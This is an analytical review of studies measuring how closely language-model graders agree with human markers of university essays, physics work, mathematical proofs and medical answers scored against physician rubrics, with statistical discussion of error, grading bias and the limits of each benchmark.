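Corsi and colleagues cite older British studies in which the correlation between two markers of the same degree work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If the first marker put an essay 12 marks above the average, a second human would on average mark it 0.8 marks lower at a correlation of 0.93, 3.6 lower at 0.7, and 6.4 lower at 0.47. The models gave about 0.27 extra marks for each extra human mark, so they would mark the same essay 8.8 lower, in addition to any general harshness. If those older correlations apply here, about 10% to 70% of that 8.8-mark drop would also have appeared with a second human marker.

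*The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, a paper on comparing two ways of measuring the same thing, recommends relating the differences to a reference measurement only when the reference is almost free of error. If both measurements contain substantial errors that don't meet some strict assumptions, it calls for repeated measurements. OpRaise had only one official mark per essay, so it couldn't separate the models' errors from those of the human markers.

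A second cause would operate even if the human marks were perfect. A marker who is unsure how good an essay is, and wants to be as close as possible to the right mark, should guess nearer to the average, because some essays that look excellent are not. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average right mark of all the essays that look equally good to that marker. If the marker's impressions correlate with the right marks at r, the best guesses have only r times the spread of the right marks. A marker who can't tell the essays apart should give them all the average mark. OpRaise's method favoured such cautious guesses, because the team picked the prompts with the smallest squared error, and all three prompts told the model how the grades are usually distributed.

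### What the narrow range still shows

The spread of the models' marks ranged from 0.47 (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham) times that of the human marks. The first problem doesn't affect this comparison in the same way, because a second human marker would normally use about as wide a range as the first. But chance widens the spread of human marks. A marker who saw the true quality of every essay would have a spread √r times the human one, which is 0.69 for r = 0.47 and 0.96 for r = 0.93. Noise in the human marks could therefore explain all of the narrowing in Claude's marks at Nottingham, but not all of it in Gemini's at Cambridge.

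We can also compare the models' spread with the spread that would minimise their error. As a fraction of the human spread, this is roughly the models' correlation with the human marks. Corsi and colleagues report how far they had to stretch the combined marks to match the human spread, and we calculated the first row below from that.

| Combined marks | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
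|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spread, relative to human marks | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Error-minimising spread | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

At Cambridge the models used a narrower range of marks than they needed to, but at the other two universities their range was, if anything, too wide given how poorly they predicted which essays the human markers preferred. This is why stretching the marks is a poor remedy. After a correction for its general harshness, Claude was off by 6.7 marks on average. Stretching its marks to the human spread raised QWK from 0.46 to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6.

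So the models use a narrow range of marks mostly because they are weak at identifying the essays that human markers put at the top and bottom. They would often not give a First to a student whose work deserves one, and we can't identify those students by rescaling the marks.

### Why the figures don't rank the universities

Models mark Cambridge essays well and Manchester Metropolitan essays badly, but the difference can't be attributed to the universities themselves because the types of work also differed. All the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams, while Manchester Metropolitan's were coursework and included research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. The University of Cambridge describes Nottingham's as a mixture of exam essays and coursework, although Corsi and colleagues count them all as coursework.

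The May announcement suggested that the range of grades explained the differences, since it was widest at Manchester Metropolitan. Corsi and colleagues found that the mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.1-mark gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even among essays with a human mark in the 60s, the models were off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. Within Manchester Metropolitan, the type of coursework made little difference to the size of the error. This doesn't show whether exams make a difference, because according to Corsi and colleagues only Cambridge contributed them.

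The range of grades affects QWK. The models' average error was the same at Nottingham as at Cambridge, but Nottingham's human marks were closer together, which left smaller differences for the models to detect.

Human markers may also agree more at one university than at another. If Manchester Metropolitan's marks are less consistent, perhaps because the assignments are so varied, even a perfect judge would agree with them less. Corsi and colleagues compare the models with the published range for agreement between human markers, 0.47 to 0.93. The combined marks' rank correlation with human marks was 0.68 at Cambridge, well inside that range, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan. But the range is too wide, and comes from courses that are too different, to show how closely human markers agree at any of the three universities. Measuring that would require at least two academics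 to mark the same essays independently, as two examiners did for school exam answers in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026).

### Physics questions, essays and plots

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used several human markers for most of its material. It compared five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on structured physics questions, essays and plots. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the structured questions, while students produced some of the essays and plots and AI produced the rest. The table shows the average of the five models' marks, except for the plots, where it gives the range for the three models that could read images.

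| Work | What the models received | Average error, % of available marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | No solution | 21.6 | 0.70 |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | No solution | 12.7 | 0.85 |
| | Correct solution | 8.3 | 0.89 |
| | Wrong solution | 31.6 | 0.77 |
| 55 sets of five short essays | No guidance | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| | Marking guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
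| | Guidance and marked examples | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 sets of 14 plots | A 0–5 quality scale | 6–10 | 0.84–0.91 |

On the school and textbook questions, giving the models a correct solution brought them fairly close to the human markers, who were off by 5.1%. That figure slightly understates human error, because each marker had helped decide the majority mark they were measured against. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that deserved none, typically a wrong number with plausible units. With the correct solution, they did so for only 2. But the number of fully correct answers that all five marked as zero rose from 9 to 12, partly because the models were too strict about rounding and wording. A wrong solution misled the models badly, as wrong references did in Krumdick and colleagues' tests.

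The models appear to do very badly on the essays, but the human markers hardly agreed with each other either. Five experienced people marked every set, and the average rank correlation between two of them was 0.054, with an ICC of 0.035. With so little agreement, even the average of their five marks is mostly noise. The usual formula for averaging raters implies that a judge that perfectly detected what the five markers had in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.4. A correlation based on 55 sets is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction, so the study could not distinguish a moderately good judge of these essays from one that guessed.

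Giving the models examples of marked work reduced their average error on the essays to 3.2 marks, less than half the 6.8 marks by which two humans typically differed. Yeadon and colleagues rightly don't count this as better marking, because the models had only learned where marks usually fall and still didn't rank the essays as the humans did. Judging from the spread of the human marks, giving every set the average mark would have produced an error of little more than 2 marks.

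This study also shows that models don't always use a narrower range of marks than humans. Without examples, the models' essay marks had a standard deviation of 11.0 against the humans' 6.1, partly because some of the five models marked more severely than others. With examples, the models' standard deviation fell to 4.3. On the plots, the models ranked the work well, but their marks had only 0.69 of the human spread. A marker that accurate would minimise its error with at least 0.84 of the human spread, so the models seem to have underused the ends of the scale, as at Cambridge. They ranked the plots well partly because the AI-generated ones were much worse than the students', averaging 41 marks out of 70 against 64.

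Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among the models could help identify which answers a human should check. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most contained 59% of the total error. On the essays, this method did worse than picking at random.

### Fifty bioscience essays under four prompts

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), a study led from Cardiff University, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues used ChatGPT to mark 50 first-year essays on seven criteria. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant through the ordinary web interface and varied only what was in the chat, so despite the title they did no training in the technical sense. In the first condition, the model received the essay and the rubric. In the second, it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. The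 third added human marks as a guide, and the fourth added both human marks and the markers' written feedback.

The models' overall marks varied less than the human marks in all four conditions. They varied least when the model marked the essays in one chat without human examples, which also produced the most generous marks, about 7 above the human average of 66. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) suggests a similar link for older models that marked answers in batches, possibly because the first answer set the standard for the rest. Kay and colleagues always used the same order and didn't analyse its effects, so the cause is uncertain. Still, starting a new chat for each essay seems a sensible precaution.

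Human examples brought the models' average mark to within about 2 to 5 marks of the human average, but they didn't make the models reliable on individual essays. Across all conditions, the models' overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. Gaps on single criteria reached 40 marks.

The most worrying figure is the slope of the models' marks against the human marks. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models gave only 0.038 more for each extra mark from the human, so an essay with a human mark of 80 would get about one mark more than an essay with 50. On the OpRaise essays the difference would be about eight marks. A slope this small is barely evidence for Kay and colleagues' suggestion that the models may broadly recognise better and weaker essays. Only one academic marked each essay, but noise alone could explain such a slope only if the human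 marks contained almost no information about quality. The finding that the models' marks covered a narrower range than the human marks is less certain, because the researchers deliberately picked essays with a wide range of human marks. This selects some marks that were extreme by luck and makes the models' range look narrower by comparison.

### Newer models and teaching assistants

Newer models still mark more harshly than university markers. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the projects 41 points out of 100 lower than the assistants did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol marked them 48 points lower. The models used a slightly different rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain some of the gap.

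Opus 5.5 nevertheless had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 14 points on the 50 projects it marked, but its correlation was 0.46. Opus 5.5 may be the better choice for ranking projects if someone corrects its scale. Corsi and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6 by adding 3.9 marks to every essay, which reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. They needed human marks for a sample of the essays to calculate the correction.

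## Comparison with mathematicians grading proofs

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, which should make it easier to mark than an essay, but the judge has to check every step because one false step can invalidate an argument that reads well. For example, if a proof wrongly claims early on that a function is continuous, the proof fails even if everything after that follows correctly from the claim. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that such an error can be completely invisible on the surface.

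Grading proofs is also partly a matter of taste. Mathematicians leave out steps that they expect the reader to fill in, so what counts as a gap depends on the audience. Graders disagree about partial credit too. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, calls it "inherently subjective" and therefore has three people grade its graduate-level proofs.

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows that a model can disagree with human graders when it doesn't share a course's conventions. Teaching assistants and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem in an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate and an undergraduate assistant chose the same rubric category for solution quality 87% of the time, but o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistant only 67% of the time. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones,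 the model's agreement fell to 33%, compared with 93% between the humans. It often found real mistakes but penalized them more severely. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's.

### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested whether unmodified models verify proofs as experts do. Five models wrote proofs for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems from ten fields. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows small flaws in the writing but no serious gap in the logic. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

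Seven models graded the same proofs under two kinds of rubric. The expert rubric accepts steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the course-specific rubric requires explicit derivations and penalises advanced theorems used without proof. The table shows results for three of the models under the expert rubric. The whole-number figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Passed, of those experts failed | Failed, of those experts passed | Agreement with experts |
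|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |

Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that experts had failed, and about one in six of its passes was wrong. A judge that passed every proof would agree with the experts 67.7% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, did only slightly better. DeepSeek-V3 was less accurate than GPT-5.2 Pro, but its overall pass rate was the closest to the experts' because its wrong passes and wrong fails largely cancelled out.

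The direction of the errors varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max, an Alibaba model, scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous, and penalise complex analysis proofs for omitting routine steps that experts are willing to leave out.

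Part of this reversal would probably appear even if a judge were equally good in both fields, because a judge can only be too lenient with faulty proofs and too harsh with sound ones. Combinatorics proofs were often faulty (Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of its problems there), while the models' complex analysis proofs were nearly all sound. At its overall error rates, DeepSeek-V3 would overstate the pass rate by about 19 percentage points in a field where experts passed 40% of the proofs, and understate it by 7 points where they passed 90%.

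Changing the rubric made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model applies its own standard of rigour despite its instructions, so better prompts won't help much. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because the experts graded only under the expert rubric, and a judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly should agree with them less. The small change in the scores themselves is stronger evidence. For example, the judges' average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926 under the course-specific rubric, which is stricter. But without expert grades under that rubric, it is hard to know how far the scores should have fallen.

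### Averages and single proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that look much better. Its test, IMO-ProofBench, has 60 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The automatic grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Both the grader and human experts marked 840 proofs written by 14 models. The grader's average mark for each model correlated with the human average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

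Each of these correlations compares 14 averages, and each average covers 30 proofs. That is good evidence that the grader can rank models, but averages can match even when many individual grades are wrong. In this invented example, three models each write 30 proofs:

| Model | Experts pass | Judge wrongly fails | Judge wrongly passes | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
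| C | 24 | 3 | 3 | 24 |

The judge gives every model exactly the right pass rate, so the correlation is 1, but 22 of its 90 verdicts are wrong, and half the proofs by model A that it passes are faulty. The correlation can be perfect even when the errors don't cancel out. If a judge got one verdict in five wrong at random, then over many proofs it would pass about 32%, 50% and 68% of the three models' work, where the experts pass 20%, 50% and 80%. These two sets of rates also have a correlation of 1.

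A high correlation is also easier to get when the models differ greatly in ability. On the advanced problems, the models' average marks from human graders ranged from 3% to 66% of the total available. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

For single proofs, Luong and colleagues used a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each human grade coincided with each automatic one. The four grades were correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). The automatic grader most often confused incorrect proofs with partial ones, which hardly affects an average because the two grades are only a point apart. More seriously, it sometimes missed errors in the overall logic or marked down correct proofs that used an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues used human grades for all their main results on proofs, and they recommend the automatic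 grader only as an addition to human checking.

Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades. The judges had to give each proof one of the four grades without seeing a reference solution or guidelines. OpenAI's o3 did best, matching the human grade 54.0% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the automatic grader, matched it 44.3% of the time. Since the four grades are about equally common, guessing would give roughly 25%. Luong and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their high correlations partly to averaging, which smooths out errors, and partly to the missing reference solution. Both changed at once, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

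*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer models on 200 of these proofs and did give them the reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision to pass or fail a proof 85.5% of the time (κ = 0.68), and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 84.0% of the time (κ = 0.65). A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Both models did clearly better than chance, but their results can't be compared directly with o3's 54.0%, because choosing between pass and fail is easier than choosing among four grades.

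GPT-oss 120B did about as well as Opus 4.7 for around 1% of the cost. Grayzel contrasts this with *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than frontier models. A reference solution apparently makes proofs much easier to judge, as it did with the financial questions Krumdick and colleagues used.

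Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs. Accepting a proof when at least two judges passed it caught 91.2% of the good proofs, but 25.6% of the accepted proofs were bad. Requiring all three to pass it lowered that share to 14.5% but caught only 77.7% of the good proofs. The stricter rule suits someone who would act on every accepted proof.

### Deliberately flawed olympiad solutions

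In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a chosen number of points under the official-style marking scheme. The most common errors were logical gaps and theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. This produced 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. Two human annotators gave the same mark to 58% of them and were within a point of each other on 85%, with a QWK of 0.76.

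The researchers then tested 20 models by prompting them directly. One setting included the reference solution and the marking scheme, and the other included neither. The table gives each model's QWK with the human marks, using the average of 16 attempts as the model's mark. The figure in brackets is how many points too high or too low the model marked on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the table shows the better of two settings.

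| Judge | With solution and scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 (−0.7) | 0.42 (−1.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 (+0.4) | 0.43 (−0.3) |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 (+1.0) | 0.48 (−0.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 (+1.2) | 0.40 (−0.2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 (+1.3) | 0.39 (+1.6) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 (+1.5) | 0.53 (−0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.03 (+0.8) |

No model agreed with the annotators as closely as they agreed with each other. With only 48 solutions to six problems, each score is uncertain by more than 0.1, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash may not be worse than a human marker. For most of the other models, the gap is too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer and larger. Averaging 16 attempts helped a little, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64 on a single attempt.

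Without the solution and the scheme, the best score was 0.53, by GPT-5 Mini. Most of the models in the table also switched from marking too generously to marking too harshly. GPT-5 Mini did worse with the scheme. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models tend to give most of the points on each line of a scheme when a solution superficially resembles it. The test can't show how often a judge would wrongly mark down a perfect proof, because only about six of the solutions have no planted error.

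The researchers also built a grading procedure, MABGrader, which leaves the model unchanged. The model first argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, focusing on the marks that look most promising. With the solution and marking scheme available, Gemini 3 Pro's QWK rose from 0.45, when it took the most common of 16 ordinary marks, to 0.63 with MABGrader. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, rose from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66, slightly less than it had achieved by averaging 16 ordinary marks. The procedure seems to be worth the extra complexity mainly for models that grade poorly when asked directly. The researchers separately improved two Qwen models by fine-tuning them on artificially flawed proofs, but those models are no longer off-the-shelf.

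### Research-level proofs and code

A new research result has no marking scheme, and often no reference solution. In July and August 2026, a group at the Technion in Israel ran the Ramanujan Challenge, which invited the public to prove ten formulas and conjectures in number theory. The organisers had unpublished proofs of eight of them. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137 submissions to those eight problems. All contained a written proof, and 120 also included code, either calculations that supported the proof or a formal version that a computer could check.

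Experts labelled the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues. Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) did the same, first with a plain prompt and then with a pipeline. The pipeline runs the code, has the model summarise the proof and the code separately, and lists conflicts between the summaries before the model gives its verdict. Both versions had similar budgets, so the pipeline had no large advantage in computing time. The table pools the three models' verdicts.

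| | Proofs, plain prompt | Proofs, pipeline | Code, plain prompt | Code, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| κ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Judge stricter than expert | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Judge more lenient than expert | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Wrongly labelled correct | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The pipeline raised agreement on code from 54.2% to 63.3%, but a judge that always answered "partial" would have matched the starting figure, because the experts gave that label to 65 of the 120 pieces of code. The pipeline also halved the share of verdicts that wrongly called code correct, which is a more useful result. Sorani and colleagues didn't test which of its steps was responsible.

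On written proofs, the pipeline only made the judges stricter. False passes fell from 29 to 20 out of 411 verdicts, but the judges marked down 35.8% of the proofs that experts considered correct, up from 28.4%, which amounts to 12 extra mistakes. Agreement fell slightly for all three models. The stricter judging might suit somebody who plans to publish whatever the judge passes, but it is bad for a mathematician searching hundreds of submissions for the few correct proofs, who would miss over a third of them.

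False passes were much rarer here than in QEDBench, making up about 12% of the verdicts on faulty or incomplete proofs under the plain prompt, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro. The newer judges may be better, but the two studies also used different problems and definitions of a pass.

The experts' verdicts also have weaknesses. Only one expert evaluated each part of a submission. Except when evaluating Lean code, the experts also read AI summaries from the same kind of pipeline, though other models wrote them. This may have brought their verdicts closer to those of judges that read similar summaries, so the improvement on code could be somewhat overstated.

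*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested models on 21 research-level proofs. Models given a direct prompt also made mistakes in both directions, repeatedly accepting invalid proofs and rejecting some valid ones for pedantic reasons. A procedure that checked the proofs step by step found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. It stopped on the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. The result is promising, but 21 proofs are too few to give a reliable error rate.

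### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof for a computer to check. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, and nobody needs to grade the argument. A writer can leave a gap with the command "sorry" or add a convenient assumption as an axiom, but simple programs can detect both. In the Ramanujan Challenge, experts judged none of the code that relied on these devices to be correct.

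Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Lean will accept an easy proof, because every even number is the sum of two odd numbers, but the intended claim will remain unproved.

A reader therefore has to compare the statement and its definitions with the original problem. Experts judged the Lean code correct in only 58% of the Ramanujan submissions whose code contained no gaps or added axioms. Lean code could fall short because its definitions didn't match the problem, it proved only part of the result or it didn't compile. The organisers also evaluated four Lean solutions to one of the two open conjectures. One was a complete proof, one proved partial results and two didn't formalise the theorem.

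*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, avoids model judges by fixing the formal statement in advance. Two separate programs compare the statement and definitions in each submission with a reference version and check the proof. If they accept a proof of the opposite answer, or a solution to a problem listed as open, the organisers review the statement, since a mistake in it could explain the result.

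If a proof is written in Lean, a grader only has to check the statement and a few definitions, which takes much less time than checking a long proof. But students rarely hand in formal proofs, so somebody would first have to translate their work. If a model does this, it may repair a gap, and Lean would then accept a proof that the student never wrote.

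## Comparison with physicians and other professionals marking against rubrics

No program can check medical advice the way Lean checks a proof, and experts who give an overall mark often disagree, as the markers of the physics essays did. Evaluators in medicine and some other fields therefore have professionals write a list of criteria for each case, and a model decides separately whether an answer meets each one.

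### One medical answer under two rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known medical test of this kind. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message that an AI model has to answer. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the answers and gave each one points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. A program then adds up the points for the criteria the answer met and divides the sum by the total positive points.

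Suppose a rubric offers 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 6 for asking about other symptoms, and takes off 8 for recommending a harmful drug. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 9/15 = 0.60. If it also recommends the drug, it scores 1/15 = 0.07.

Under the rules in the grader's prompt, an answer must cover every part of a criterion to meet it, but it needn't include every example listed after "such as". For a criterion with negative points, the grader must reply "met" when the answer has the fault described. This is easy to get backwards, so the prompt includes worked examples.

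Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the conversations and their rubrics to Japanese health care with physicians' help, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 told a user with acute chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, so the translated rubric gave 9 points for naming a Brazilian emergency number, and the answer missed them. It also lost points for not telling the user to take aspirin. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the Japanese one, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts differed. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about the emergency number, but 48 met the Japanese version.

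The grader apparently applied both rubrics correctly, but only one of them suited a patient in Japan. If physicians mark against the same criteria as the grader, comparing their verdicts can show whether the grader applies the rubric correctly, but not whether the rubric covers what matters.

Hisada and colleagues also found mistakes in HealthBench's original criteria, so even a grader that applied them perfectly would give some wrong marks. One rubric took off 8 points for telling a user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and keep the patient safe. Another, for a breastfeeding woman on an antidepressant, took off 10 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses without asking her psychiatrist, but gave 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses.

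### OpenAI's check of its grader

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's grader and compared its verdicts with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physician data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, usually with two physicians per pair.

OpenAI measured agreement by macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

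F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician call met, FP the number that only the grader calls met, and FN the number that only the physician calls met. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent one for "not met". Like κ, it gives little credit for always choosing the commoner verdict. Physicians replied "met" 77% of the time, but a grader that always did so would score only 0.44. One that replied "met" at random 77% of the time would score 0.50.

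GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same as physicians' agreement with each other, so the model had roughly reached the highest level that physicians' own disagreement allows. Their finding that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations supports this, because it implies a macro F1 between two physicians of just under 0.7.

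This ceiling on agreement is low, however, and differences in physicians' strictness explain little of the disagreement, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important context, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases might therefore raise agreement, but only a little, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

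The check also covered only 34 general criteria that recur in many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. These are usually more specific, so they may be easier to apply consistently.

### Later checks against physicians

Three projects from 2026 tested newer graders. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues had two oncology fellows use 424 criteria to mark answers to questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues compared two groups of physicians, 135 people in all, on 82,500 verdicts about answers to Chinese medical cases. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians mark an answer to each Japanese conversation, and a panel settled their disagreements. Hisada's team also ran a smaller check on 52 English conversations, using the physician verdicts that OpenAI had published.

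| Test | Grader | Measure | Grader with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Macro F1 | 0.709 | just under 0.7 (estimate) |
| PanCanBench | GPT-5 | κ | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| ClinConsensus | GPT-5.1 | Macro F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| JHealthBench-L, Japanese | Five models in nine settings | Macro F1 | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 |
| JHealthBench-L, English | Several graders | Macro F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |

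In PanCanBench and ClinConsensus, the graders agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. In the Japanese test, the best graders were probably close to a single physician rather than better than one, although their scores seem much better than the 0.756 agreement between one physician and another. The graders were scored against the panel's final labels, which contain fewer individual mistakes than one physician's verdicts. Against those labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader, but these scores are too high because the physicians' own verdicts helped determine the labels.

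The English check avoids this problem because it used the individual physicians' verdicts. In that check, the graders were about 0.06 below the physicians. The sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result provides no evidence that graders have improved on these general criteria since GPT-4.1.

Some projects set a formal standard for an acceptable grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with the majority vote of three senior physicians. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the confidence interval for that score includes the physicians' average. The second condition is a little perverse because a smaller sample widens the interval, making it easier to pass.

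Agreement figures can also hide a consistent bias. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 judged 36.9% of the criteria to be met, an average of about 11 of the 30 per case, while the two groups of physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% to be met, or about 15 and 16. All nine settings in the Japanese test were also too strict. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for whole answers averaged 0.22 below those based on the panel's labels, while those of Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, averaged 0.05 below. Zhu found the opposite bias in Claude Haiku 4.5, which was too generous when marking science answers against a checklist.

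A model's score on such a test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it. Rankings vary less between graders. On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 and a second, less strict grader placed four of the same models in the top five.

Larger models were not better at applying rubrics. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest agreement in the Japanese test, and it did better without written reasoning. In ClinConsensus, the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.777 without special training, slightly above GPT-5.1. Training on physicians' verdicts raised its score to 0.826, but the trained version is no longer off-the-shelf.

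### Errors that the rubric doesn't mention

A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by putting medical errors into answers without looking at the criteria. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. A second model made one change to an answer, choosing from 13 types of error such as a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis or an invented study. In advice about a child's ear infection, for example, one change replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children. A program and another model checked each change before the researchers used it.

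Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, looked at 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers graded both versions of each answer against the same rubric. They used HealthBench and two similar tests: LiveMedBench, which draws on medical cases from the internet, and HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' conversations with a chatbot.

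| Test | Error lowered the score | Score unchanged | Error raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Even the first column is too favourable to the rubrics. A medical error should hardly ever raise a score, so most of the increases are probably noise, where the grader marked an unrelated criterion inconsistently. The same noise must also lower some scores. If it lowers scores as often as it raises them, the errors themselves lowered the score in only about 20% of the HealthBench pairs, 9% of the LiveMedBench pairs and 3% of the HealthBench Professional pairs. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so an error is less likely to affect any of them.

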